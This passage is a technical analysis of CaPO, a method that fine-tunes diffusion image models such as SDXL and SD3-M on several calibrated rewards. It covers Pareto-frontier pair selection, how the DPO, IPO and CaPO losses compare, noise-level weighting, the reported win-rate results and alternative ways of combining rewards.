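4. Remove any image on both frontiers from the set of possible winners.
5. At each training step that uses the prompt, draw a winner at random from the remaining upper images and a loser at random from the lower ones.
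6. Average each image's calibrated rewards. The winner's average minus the loser's is the margin that CaPO's loss uses as its target.

Comparing 120 pairs of images on three rewards takes almost no compute, since it requires only 360 comparisons of two numbers. CaPO takes its sorting method from NSGA-II, a 2002 algorithm for problems with several objectives. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for tuning prompts, explains that the NSGA-II sort finds the undominated candidates, sets them aside, and repeats this on the rest until none remain. The last group may miss part of the lower frontier, because an image in an earlier group may also dominate nothing. Running the sort again with every score reversed gives the lower frontier directly.

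Step 4 deals with images that no other image dominates and that dominate no other. Suppose a seventh image, G, matched the prompt better than all the others but was also the ugliest. No image would beat it on both rewards, and it would beat none on both, so it would be on both frontiers. (Adding an image changes the other calibrated rewards a little, but not their order.)

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* describes removing such images only from the winners. G could then still be chosen as a loser, and in every pair that included it, the loser would match the prompt better than the winner. Removing such images from both sets would avoid this.

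If two rewards disagree completely about a prompt's images, every image is on both frontiers. Step 4 then leaves no winners, so the prompt supplies no training pairs.

### Nine pairs instead of one

If a developer adds the two rewards with equal weight, B has the highest total and F the lowest, so the pair is B over F. FRS allows any of the three upper images to be the winner and any of the three lower images to be the loser:

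| Pair | Lead in prompt match | Lead in aesthetics | Lead in average | Does the winner dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | +0.35 | −0.20 | +0.075 | no |
| A over E | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.100 | yes |
| A over F | +0.65 | −0.25 | +0.200 | no |
| B over D | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.150 | yes |
| B over E | −0.10 | +0.45 | +0.175 | no |
| B over F | +0.45 | +0.10 | +0.275 | yes |
| C over D | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.075 | no |
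| C over E | −0.40 | +0.60 | +0.100 | no |
| C over F | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.200 | yes |

The winner dominates the loser in only four of the nine pairs. In the other five, the loser is better on one of the rewards, and when C is preferred over E, E matches the prompt much better. This can happen because images on the upper frontier are those that no other image dominates, and such an image doesn't necessarily dominate the loser it is paired with.

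The conflicting pairs correspond to different weightings of the rewards. If prompt match had 70% of the weight, the best and worst images would be A and F, and if it had 30%, they would be C and E. With any positive weights, the best image is on the upper frontier and the worst is on the lower one, so FRS includes every pair that a weighted sum could choose, except pairs that use an image on both frontiers. FRS treats all these pairs as acceptable, which avoids having to choose weights.

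FRS also gives the model more varied data. According to the project page for *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, CaPO draws a new random pair at each training step instead of fixing one pair per prompt. SDXL trained on batches of 256 pairs for up to 10,000 steps, or about 26 draws for each of the 100,000 prompts. With nine pairs available, the model would probably train on nearly all of them, whereas selecting by the sum would give it B over F all 26 times. An advantage for FRS over the sum could therefore come partly from this variety, not only from the frontiers.

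### Good images can make a worse model

Kyungmin Lee and colleagues say that pulling the model toward the upper frontier and away from the lower one helps it reach Pareto optimality, where no reward can improve without another getting worse. But dominance between images differs from dominance between models, which *ParetoSlider* defines by comparing the models' average scores on each reward.

Suppose one model makes images like A half the time and images like C the other half. Its average score is 0.55 for both prompt match and aesthetics. A second model that always makes images like B scores 0.60 and 0.65, so it dominates the first, even though A and C are both on the upper frontier. Training on undominated images therefore doesn't guarantee an undominated model. The result also depends on how much training favors each image, and FRS draws A, B and C equally often.

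### When the winner has the lower average

All nine pairs above have a positive margin, but FRS doesn't ensure this. Here are four images for another prompt:

| Image | Prompt match | Aesthetics | Average | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.42 | upper |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | upper |
| R | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.34 | lower |
| S | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.59 | lower |

P dominates R, and Q dominates S. P is on the upper frontier because no image matches the prompt better, and S is on the lower frontier because it matches the prompt worst and is less attractive than Q. FRS can therefore draw P as the winner and S as the loser, even though P has a lower average than S (0.42 versus 0.59).

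What happens next depends on the loss. Let $g$ be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, after multiplication by $\beta$. For this pair, the two losses at a single noise level are:

$$\text{DPO: } -\log \sigma(g) \qquad\qquad \text{CaPO: } \big((0.42 - 0.59) - g\big)^2 = (-0.17 - g)^2$$

At the start of training, $g$ is zero. The DPO loss falls as $g$ rises, so training makes P more likely relative to S. The label shows only that P is the winner, so the loss can't account for S's better average. CaPO's regression target corrects the direction by putting the lowest loss at $g = -0.17$, so training makes S more likely relative to P.

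CaPO's loss is the same whichever image is called the winner, because swapping the two images reverses the sign of both the target and $g$ and leaves the square unchanged. In DPO, swapping them trains the model to prefer the other image. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method with a fixed target of 1 for every pair, has the same problem. Even so, FRS gave DPO better scores than the sum did in CaPO's experiments, so reversed pairs don't necessarily cancel out the benefits of FRS.

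CaPO's correction has the drawback of reintroducing reward weights, because its target is the difference between two plain averages, which weight every reward equally. The four targets for this prompt are consistent with each other, so a model that met all of them would rank the images by average, in the order Q, S, P, R. CaPO uses the frontiers to select which images to compare, but it uses an equal-weight sum to determine which one to favor and by how much.

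The correction also depends on the scale of each reward, so the corrected sign is reliable only if the calibration is. In this example, aesthetics has a much wider range than prompt match, so it mostly determines the average. With percentile ranks, P would average 0.67 and S 0.33, so P over S would have a positive margin.

### A possible extra rule in the figure

The written description of FRS has no step that rejects a pair, despite the name. The overview figure in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* suggests there may be one. Its caption mentions accepted and rejected pairs, and the figure splits the six possible pairings of an upper image (1, 2 or 3) with a lower image (4 or 5) into two groups: (1,4), (2,4), (2,5) and (3,5) in one, and (1,5) and (3,4) in the other.

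This looks like a test for dominance. If images 1 and 3 are at opposite ends of the upper frontier, image 1 can dominate the nearby loser 4 but not the distant loser 5, and image 3 can dominate loser 5 but not loser 4. Image 2, in the middle, can dominate both losers.

No cutoff on the difference in a combined score could produce these groups. Accepting (1,4) but not (3,4) would require image 1 to have a higher combined score than image 3. Accepting (3,5) but not (1,5) would require image 3 to have the higher score.

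But neither the paper's text nor the project page mentions a dominance test, and both describe drawing pairs from the two sets after removing duplicates. In the first example, following the text would mean training on all nine pairs, while following the figure would probably mean training on four. The figure's rule would also exclude P over S, which would prevent reversed margins.

### More rewards, larger frontiers

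Each added reward gives an image another way to avoid being dominated, so both frontiers grow. Suppose that the rewards are independent, meaning that an image's score on one says nothing about its scores on the others. With two rewards, the expected size of the upper frontier is easy to work out. Put the 16 images in order from best to worst on the first reward. The image in position $k$ is undominated only if it has the best second score among the first $k$ images, and the chance of that is $1/k$. Adding up the chances gives

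$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 3.4$$

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, use a formula that works for any number of rewards. For $N$ images and $L$ rewards, the expected size of either frontier is

$$N \int_{[0,1]^L} (1 - u_1 u_2 \cdots u_L)^{N-1} \, du$$

Here $u_j$ is the probability that an image scores higher than a random other image on reward $j$. The product is the probability that it scores higher on every reward, so the expression in brackets, raised to the power $N-1$, is the probability that it dominates none of the other images. Images that dominate no others form the lower frontier, and the upper frontier has the same expected size by symmetry. The formula holds for any reward distributions, as long as the rewards are independent and have no ties.

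For 16 images, it gives the sizes in the second column. The other two columns come from similar calculations:

| Independent rewards | Images on the upper frontier | Of these, also on the lower frontier | Pairs, out of 120, in which one image dominates the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 60 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 30 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 15 |

With four rewards, well over half the images are undominated, so being on the upper frontier says little about an image's quality. More than a quarter of the images are on both frontiers, and each new reward halves the number of pairs with a clear winner. With eight rewards, other images would dominate fewer than one of the 16 images on average. (Ilienko and Jin also give a well-known approximation, $(\log N)^{L-1}/(L-1)!$, but it is meant for very large $N$. For 16 images and four rewards it gives 3.6 instead of 9.5.)

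Large frontiers also contain more images that score well on one reward but poorly on others. The image with the highest score on any one reward is undominated, unless there is a tie, no matter how bad its other scores are. If an aesthetic model overrates garish color, the most garish image may become a possible winner on that score alone. A sum would count its poor scores against it, as CaPO's averaged target does, but DPO with FRS would not.

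Real rewards are rarely independent. If two rewards rank the images identically, each frontier shrinks to a single image. If they rank them in exactly opposite orders, both frontiers contain all 16. For intermediate cases, suppose that two rewards follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$. The chance that one of two random images dominates the other is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

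This is 67% for a correlation of 0.5, 50% for no correlation and 33% for a correlation of −0.5.

Some of CaPO's three rewards probably rise together, while others conflict. Kyungmin Lee and colleagues found that training on MPS often raised VILA too, which they attribute to the importance of aesthetics in overall preference. They also warn that optimizing aesthetics often weakens prompt match. The agreement between MPS and VILA would make the frontiers smaller than 6.5 images, and the conflict between aesthetics and prompt match would make them larger.

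The database researchers Shang and Kitsuregawa argue that real data tends to be anti-correlated, and that estimates of frontier size based on independence are meaningless for such data. The table is therefore a reference point, not a prediction for a particular set of reward models. A developer can count the images on each frontier directly. A developer who measures correlations between rewards instead should compute them across images for the same prompt, because an easy prompt can raise every score at once and make rewards appear to agree even when they rank that prompt's images in opposite orders.

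### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep only pairs in which the winner dominates the loser. In the first example, this leaves A over E, B over D, B over F and C over F. Each pair has a positive margin, so its direction is the same under DPO and CaPO.

Every possible winner still has at least one partner under this rule. After step 4, each possible winner dominates at least one image. If that image isn't on the lower frontier, it dominates another image, which the winner must also dominate. Following this chain always leads to an image on the lower frontier.

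*POCA* (2026), which trains models to draw text inside images, uses Pareto sorting during online training for a similar purpose, removing ambiguous signals.

The drawback is that the model is not trained on direct comparisons in which one quality comes at the expense of another. A beats F by a wide margin on prompt match and loses by a smaller one on aesthetics. Many people would prefer A, but the rule discards the pair. Training on consistent winners can also teach a model mostly one quality, as the latent reward model's reliance on beauty showed.

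A minimum average margin allows some trade-offs between rewards. Requiring a lead of at least 0.15 keeps five of the nine pairs. The winner dominates in three of them (B over D, B over F and C over F) but not in the other two (A over F and B over E). This cutoff drops A over E, where A is better on both rewards but only slightly. Even a cutoff of zero would exclude P over S.

Another version limits how far the winner may trail on any single reward. A limit of 0.10 adds B over E to the four dominance pairs but excludes C over E, because C trails by 0.40 in prompt match. Unlike dominance alone, both versions depend on the scales of the rewards. A limit of 0.10 is strict for a reward that ranges from 0.15 to 0.85, but it allows almost any deficit for one that ranges from 0.40 to 0.55.

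Dropping a reward can turn a conflicting pair into a clear one, but never the reverse. This is most useful when the reward is unreliable. A reward that is pure noise would break about half of the dominance relations at random and put some poor images on the upper frontier. *Strong Reward Only* reports that optimizing several rewards doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking, and that success depends critically on how reliable the reward models are.

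Without a reward for prompt match, however, the selection rule could favor beautiful images of the wrong thing. If two reliable rewards mostly agree, averaging them before finding the frontiers would lose less information than dropping either, but each would need a weight.

When a frontier has too many candidates, *CRAFT* keeps a subset whose scores are as far apart as possible. This would preserve variety among the winners, but it wouldn't help with conflicting pairs, because it favors candidates at the ends of the frontier. Those candidates do well on some rewards at the expense of others, so they are the most likely to score below a loser on at least one reward.

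A developer can also keep the conflicting pairs and tell the model which rewards disagree. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), the model receives the prompt and a list of which rewards each image wins. C over E would then count as a win on aesthetics and a loss on prompt match instead of an overall win. Every reward model must label each pair, and the quality of the result depends on the accuracy of those labels.

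## Training on calibrated pairs and what the experiments found

After CaPO selects a pair, its loss trains the model until the gap between the two images' implicit rewards matches their margin in calibrated reward. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* compares this loss with DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO). As before, let $g$ be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, after multiplication by the drift coefficient $\beta$. At a single noise level, the three losses are:

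$$\text{DPO: } -\log \sigma(g) \qquad\quad \text{IPO: } (1 - g)^2 \qquad\quad \text{CaPO: } (\Delta R - g)^2$$

DPO sets no target for the gap between winner and loser, so its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO sets a target of 1 for every pair. CaPO sets each pair's target to its margin $\Delta R$, the winner's calibrated reward minus the loser's. In the earlier example of four images with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the best image had a calibrated reward of 0.855 and the worst had 0.145, so the target for that pair is 0.71.

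The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two images apart at different values of $g$, measured as the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. A negative number means that training pulls the images back together.

| Current gap $g$ | DPO | IPO | CaPO, target 0.71 | CaPO, target 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.42 | −0.70 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.70 |
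| 3 | 0.05 | −4.00 | −4.58 | −5.70 |

At the start of training, when $g$ is zero, DPO and IPO weight every pair equally, while CaPO weights the wide-margin pair almost five times as heavily as the narrow-margin one. Later, if a pair's $g$ overshoots its target, CaPO and IPO move it back, which DPO never does.

### Why IPO sets a target

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO to stop DPO from overfitting. If one answer beats another in every comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula can match that 100% preference only with an infinite reward gap, so the ideal DPO model never produces the losing answer, no matter how large $\beta$ is. If 80% of people prefer one answer but the dataset contains only one vote, the data may still show a 100% preference for it. A reward model that always labels a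 pair the same way also produces a 100% preference.

IPO instead maximizes the model's win rate, minus the usual penalty for drift. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. If the reference model produces two answers equally often and one always beats the other, the better answer has a win rate of 0.75 against a random answer from the reference model, because half the time it is compared with itself and ties. The ideal IPO model then produces the better answer 62% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 99% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal DPO model produces it 100% of the time for both values of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained tiny models that choose among three options, but they didn't test IPO on language or image models.

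CaPO has the same goal as IPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO's reward as the expected win rate over the reference model, which CaPO's calibrated reward estimates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a loss that, like CaPO's, fits the difference between two win rates. They then replace the win rates with individual wins and losses, since a human dataset contains only those. They prove that this changes the loss only by a constant if both answers are drawn at random from the same model. This holds because an answer's average result against random opponents is its win rate.

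Pair selection breaks this condition. If every pair consists of the best and worst of 16 images, the winner never faces a random opponent, and IPO's target of 1 contains no information about how much better it is. CaPO's target doesn't depend on how the pair was chosen, because it comes from comparisons with all 16 images. This is a good theoretical reason to prefer CaPO to IPO for selected pairs. (The original IPO target is 0.5 in these units, but halving the target has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.)

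### A forerunner that used raw scores

CaPO also builds on *PRDP*, in which Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to predict the difference in raw reward between two of its own images from the denoising paths that produced them. They proved that a model that predicts every difference perfectly also maximizes the standard objective of reward minus drift.

Training was unstable, and the images soon turned into noise. Deng and colleagues fixed this by limiting how far each update could move the model. With this limit, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on more than 100,000 prompts. Its average HPSv2 score on Pick-a-Pic test prompts rose from 0.2665 to 0.3050, while DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered the original model's score to 0.2501.

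To train on several rewards, Deng and colleagues had to weight the raw scores by hand: 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for an aesthetic score. CaPO instead calibrates the scores and averages them equally.

PRDP also generates new images as the model changes, while CaPO trains on a fixed set from the base model. Deng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 45 prompts, with 51,200 scored images and the same number of updates for each. Training on new images matched the fixed set's final result after about a tenth of the run, then kept improving. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that training on a fixed set often converges slowly and leave an online version of CaPO to future work.

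### What the drift coefficient does

In CaPO and IPO, $\beta$ determines how much the model has to change to reach the target. Ignoring the noise weighting for now, $g$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two images' improvements in denoising error. For a target of 0.71, the improvement on the winner must therefore exceed that on the loser by:

- 0.0024 if $\beta$ is 300
- 0.0014 if $\beta$ is 500
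- 0.0007 if $\beta$ is 1,000

As with DPO, a larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model.

*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) points out that the Diffusion-DPO loss does not guarantee that the error on the winner falls, and the same is true of IPO and CaPO.

### Weighting the noise levels

CaPO also changes how much each noise level counts. It multiplies the difference in denoising error by a weight that depends on the log-SNR $\lambda$ and a bias $b$:

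$$w(\lambda) = \sigma(b - \lambda)$$

The weight is close to 1 when the image is very noisy and falls toward 0 as the image becomes clean. With the bias of 1.5 that Lee and colleagues chose for SDXL, the weight is 0.996 at a log-SNR of −4, 0.82 at 0 and 0.08 at 4. Training therefore emphasizes the noise levels that determine overall composition and gives much less weight to those that determine fine detail. Lee and colleagues describe this as using a different drift coefficient, $\beta w(\lambda)$, at each noise level.

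(The formula for the weight in the supplement has the opposite sign, which would give the most weight to nearly clean images. This is probably a misprint, because the main text and the rest of the derivation both have the weight fall as the log-SNR rises.)

SD3-M predicts the direction from noise to image, so its weight has a different shape. Lee and colleagues sample the log-SNR evenly from −10 to 10 and multiply the loss by a bell-shaped weight that peaks at the bias $b$. The best bias they found for this model was −1. They attribute the difference from SDXL to the models' compressed images, which have 16 channels in SD3-M and 4 in SDXL.

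### The training recipe

Lee and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people wrote for image generators. Each base model generated 16 images per prompt and trained only on its own images.

| Setting | SDXL | SD3-M |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Images per prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Pairs per training step | 256 | 256 |
| Maximum steps | 10,000 | 5,000 |
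| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000015 |
| $\beta$ values tried for CaPO | 300, 500, 1,000 | 30, 50, 100 |
| $\beta$ values tried for IPO | 500, 1,000, 2,000 | 50, 100, 200 |
| $\beta$ values tried for DPO | 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | 100, 200, 300 |
| Noise-weighting bias $b$ | 1.5 | −1.0 |

All three losses used the noise weighting, so it can't explain the differences between them. However, Lee and colleagues report testing different biases only with CaPO, so the weighting may have suited DPO and IPO less well.

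The results below are win rates over the base model. Lee and colleagues generated images with the trained and base models, compared each image from one with each image from the other, and counted how often the trained model's image scored higher. The scores came from the same reward models that supplied the training signal, so the win rates show whether training raised those scores, not whether people liked the images more.

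Lee and colleagues also saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps and kept the one with the highest win rate on a subset of Parti prompts, a standard test set. They evaluated SDXL on Parti prompts too, so its results may be slightly too high for every method. The SD3-M results don't have this problem because they come from a different test set, DPG-Bench.

### Training on one reward

With one reward, each prompt supplied a single pair, the best and worst of its 16 images. The table gives the win rates in percent:

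| Trained on | Loss | SDXL: MPS | SDXL: VQAscore | SDXL: VILA | SD3-M: MPS | SD3-M: VQAscore | SD3-M: VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS (overall preference) | DPO | 58.5 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 53.2 | 54.4 |
| | IPO | 56.8 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 48.3 |
| | CaPO | 61.1 | 49.7 | 64.9 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 63.4 |
| VQAscore (prompt match) | DPO | 53.1 | 50.6 | 55.9 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
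| | IPO | 53.1 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 51.1 |
| | CaPO | 55.5 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| VILA (aesthetics) | DPO | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 | 53.1 | 48.7 | 70.1 |
| | IPO | 53.3 | 48.5 | 76.1 | 58.3 | 50.2 | 70.8 |
| | CaPO | 54.1 | 49.6 | 83.1 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 74.0 |

CaPO has the highest win rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons. IPO is ahead in the other two, on VQAscore when SDXL is trained on MPS and on MPS when SD3-M is trained on VILA, although *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* says that CaPO leads on every reward.

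Aesthetic quality was much easier to improve than prompt match. Training SDXL on VILA with CaPO raised its VILA win rate to 83.1%, while training it on VQAscore raised its VQAscore win rate to only 53.2%.

The VILA rows also show how training affects prompt match, which the VILA reward does not measure. On SDXL, DPO's win rate against the base model on VQAscore was 46.4%, so its images matched their prompts less well than the base model's did. CaPO's win rate was 49.6%, a smaller loss, even though CaPO improved aesthetics slightly more. On SD3-M, DPO's win rate was 48.7% and CaPO's was 50.8%, so CaPO avoided the loss there.

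The supplement shows an example of this failure with a prompt for a cat sitting on a box with a drawing of an elephant on it. After SDXL trains on VILA alone, the whole picture, not just the elephant, looks like a drawing.

Deng and colleagues found a more extreme version in an experiment with another aesthetic model and 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO, which had no drift penalty, eventually produced similar images regardless of the prompt. PRDP, which had one, made the images more attractive while still showing the right animals. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result fits the theory that a drift penalty protects qualities the reward doesn't measure.

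### Training on three rewards

Lee and colleagues then trained on MPS, VQAscore and VILA together in three ways. The first adds the calibrated rewards and pairs the image with the highest total with the one with the lowest. The second merges the weights of the three models that had each trained on one reward. The third is frontier-based rejection sampling (FRS). The win rates were:

| Loss | Method | SDXL: MPS | SDXL: VQAscore | SDXL: VILA | SD3-M: MPS | SD3-M: VQAscore | SD3-M: VILA |
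|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum | 57.2 | 52.1 | 71.9 | 55.3 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| | Merged | 56.5 | 52.2 | 74.3 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 63.4 |
| | FRS | 58.1 | 52.9 | 78.6 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 68.7 |
| IPO | Sum | 57.4 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 53.9 | 58.9 |
| | Merged | 55.4 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 60.4 |
| | FRS | 57.8 | 52.0 | 74.4 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 64.7 |
| CaPO | Sum | 61.2 | 52.5 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
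| | Merged | 59.4 | 52.8 | 77.6 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 67.6 |
| | FRS | 61.2 | 54.6 | 79.2 | 59.0 | 55.7 | 69.3 |

Training on three rewards together sacrificed little performance on each one. SDXL trained with CaPO and FRS did as well on MPS as the model trained on MPS alone (61.2% and 61.1%) and better on VQAscore than the model trained on VQAscore alone (54.6% and 53.2%). The single-reward model did better only on VILA, with 83.1% compared with 79.2%. The same pattern holds for SD3-M.

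FRS never does worse than the sum, but its advantage is mostly in aesthetics. Averaged over the three losses and two base models, it beats the sum by 8.4 points on VILA, 1.1 on VQAscore and 0.9 on MPS. With CaPO on SDXL, FRS and the sum tie on MPS.

A possible reason is that FRS puts the most attractive image for a prompt on the upper frontier even if it scores poorly on the other two rewards, whereas selecting by the sum of the rewards may exclude it. FRS also produces more varied pairs, which may have helped.

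Merging beats FRS in three cases, all on SD3-M: on VQAscore with DPO, and on MPS with IPO and CaPO. Both MPS leads are under half a point. The VQAscore lead, 54.7% to 53.2%, is less impressive than it looks because the merged model's average VQAscore was 0.908, the same as the base model's, while FRS averaged 0.909. Lee and colleagues explain that win rates and average scores can diverge when a model improves a lot on some prompts and fails on others.

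Some of these improvements are small when measured by average score. CaPO with FRS raised SDXL's MPS from 11.30 to 11.66, its VQAscore from 0.826 to 0.839 and its VILA score from 5.953 to 6.340. On SD3-M, it raised MPS from 13.39 to 13.58, VQAscore from 0.908 to 0.914 and the VILA score from 5.793 to 5.943.

### Against a model trained on human choices

Lee and colleagues also compared CaPO with the published Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL, which had trained on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic. They took the same 58,000 or so prompts, generated 16 images for each with SDXL, and let PickScore choose the best and worst. They trained one model on these pairs with DPO and another with CaPO:

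| Model | PickScore | MPS | VQAscore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, human choices | 22.71 | 11.59 | 0.834 | 6.049 |
| DPO, SDXL's own images and PickScore | 22.74 | 11.59 | 0.825 | 6.074 |
| CaPO, SDXL's own images and PickScore | 22.83 | 11.71 | 0.838 | 6.141 |

Replacing the human data with generated images and a reward model made little difference on three of the scores but lowered VQAscore from 0.834 to 0.825, about the level of the original SDXL (0.826). So matching the training images to the model showed no advantage with DPO alone, even though this version also had the new noise weighting.

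CaPO improved all four scores. It chose pairs by the same rule as DPO, so its gain over DPO in this table comes from the loss and its calibrated targets, not from FRS. It needed no new human labels, although PickScore was trained on human choices in Pick-a-Pic.

### Which changes made the difference

The noise weighting is an easily overlooked part of CaPO, but it had a large effect. Lee and colleagues trained CaPO with FRS on three rewards again, changing only the weighting:

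| Base model | Weighting | MPS | VQAscore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Constant | 56.5 | 51.8 | 70.8 |
| | Sigmoid, $b = 1.0$ | 59.1 | 54.5 | 73.3 |
| | Sigmoid, $b = 1.5$ | 61.2 | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| | Sigmoid, $b = 2.0$ | 58.6 | 52.6 | 75.2 |
| SD3-M | Constant | 54.9 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| | Sigmoid, $b = 0$ | 57.0 | 53.9 | 66.9 |
| | Sigmoid, $b = -1.0$ | 59.0 | 55.7 | 69.3 |

With these results, the contribution of each part of the method can be compared. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, from replacing one part at a time and ending with the full method:

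| Change | SDXL: MPS | SDXL: VQAscore | SDXL: VILA | SD3-M: MPS | SD3-M: VQAscore | SD3-M: VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weighting to sigmoid | +4.7 | +2.8 | +8.4 | +4.1 | +2.1 | +13.6 |
| Sum to FRS | 0 | +2.1 | +4.2 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +12.3 |
| DPO loss to CaPO loss | +3.1 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| IPO loss to CaPO loss | +3.4 | +2.6 | +4.8 | +3.5 | +1.1 | +4.6 |

The weighting made the biggest difference in every case except SD3-M's VQAscore. On SDXL, CaPO with constant weighting did worse on all three rewards than DPO with sigmoid weighting (58.1, 52.9 and 78.6). A developer who already uses Diffusion-DPO might therefore gain more from changing the weighting than from changing the loss, though Lee and colleagues didn't test the weighting separately with DPO.

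These differences are uncertain because each result is a single number without error bars. Raising the bias from 1.5 to 2.0 changes the weight at a log-SNR of 0 only from 0.82 to 0.88, yet the VILA win rate falls by 4 points. Either training is very sensitive to the bias or results vary by several points from run to run. If they vary that much, some of the smaller gains in the table could be due to chance.

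Changing the weighting also changes the overall strength of the training signal, and Lee and colleagues don't report retuning $\beta$ for the constant weighting. In *Timestep Weighting*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in most of their experiments on small images by giving every weighting the same initial loss size. The weighting still mattered a lot, and the best one depended on the reward. It generally put more weight on high noise for rewards for making an image look like a car than for a reward for matching the edges in a reference image. For three of their six rewards, a schedule that moved from high noise to low noise during training beat the best fixed weighting in the family they tested.

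*TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) gives a reason to emphasize high noise. It found that rewards vary more at noisier steps, but standard GRPO updates give the most influence to low-noise steps, which barely affect the content of the image. It therefore weights each step in proportion to its noise level. Both studies used online training instead of fixed pairs, so they support the general idea of CaPO's weighting but not its particular bias. The best bias may also differ between aesthetics and prompt match, but Lee and colleagues used one bias per base model for every reward.

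### The missing test of calibration

Neither the paper nor its supplement compares calibrated targets with raw ones. Every CaPO model trained on calibrated rewards, and the sum baseline also used a sum of calibrated rewards. The experiments therefore don't show how much calibration contributes.

The comparison with IPO is the closest evidence, since CaPO's and IPO's losses have the same squared form and differ only in their targets. CaPO's advantage suggests that varying the target from pair to pair helps. But raw score differences would also vary the target, and PRDP got good results with them.

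With one reward, calibration changes only the relative size of the targets. Suppose the scores in the four-image example doubled from 2, 1, 0 and −1 to 4, 2, 0 and −2. The raw target would double from 3 to 6, but the calibrated target would rise only from 0.71 to 0.91. Calibration may therefore keep a few prompts with very large score gaps from dominating training.

A direct test would train on the same pairs with the same noise weighting and change only the target, comparing raw differences, standardized differences, percentile ranks and calibrated rewards. Each version would need its own search for $\beta$, because the targets differ in size. With several rewards, the test would also need to vary their weights, since a raw average could fail simply because one reward has a larger scale.

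## Other ways to combine several rewards

CaPO selects pairs with FRS, then averages the calibrated rewards to set a training target. Other methods combine the rewards into a single score, merge the weights of trained models, take a vote across the rewards on each pair, set a target for each prompt, or let the user control the combination through a setting.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum turns several rewards into one score:

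$$r(x,c) = w_1 r_1(x,c) + w_2 r_2(x,c) + \cdots + w_L r_L(x,c)$$

Any single-reward method can then train on the weighted sum. *ParetoSlider* restates a guarantee from classical optimization theory that if every weight is positive and training finds the model with the highest average sum, no other available model dominates it. A dominating model would be at least as good on every reward and better on at least one, so its average sum would be higher.

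The guarantee doesn't ensure the balance the developer asked for. *ParetoSlider* shows that if a method adds the raw rewards and then standardizes the total within each group of images, each reward's effective weight is its stated weight times its standard deviation. With equal stated weights and the spreads given earlier for images of a single prompt (0.124 for ICT and 0.0011 for HP), ICT would count 113 times as much as HP. Standardizing each reward before adding removes this distortion.

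A weighted sum can also miss compromises between rewards. Suppose a developer can produce only three models, whose average scores on two rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None of them dominates another. But if the weights add up to 1, the third model's weighted sum is always 0.4 and the better of the other two always has at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the third model.

Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on weighted sums of ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS, using four sets of weights. For each reward, they measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's image scored higher than the original model's. With weights of 4:4:1:1, HPS had a tenth of the total weight, but its win rate was 79.9%, compared with 52.0% for ICT and 57.2% for HP. With equal weights, the HPS win rate was 83.0%. CLIP's win rate was below 50% for all four sets. So the weights had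 little effect on which reward improved most.

### Merging models trained on one reward each

Every new set of weights for a sum requires another training run. Rewarded soups avoid this by training one model per reward and then averaging the models' weights:

$$\theta = w_1 \theta_1 + w_2 \theta_2 + \cdots + w_L \theta_L$$

Three training runs then cover every balance of three rewards. *Rewarded soups* (2023) tested this on a diffusion model, among other systems. The base model generated 10,000 images, and each single-reward model was trained on them with a denoising loss that counted high-reward images more heavily. Training changed only 10% of the network's weights. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) merged a model trained for aesthetics with one trained to make images easy to compress, and found that the merged model could satisfy both rewards.

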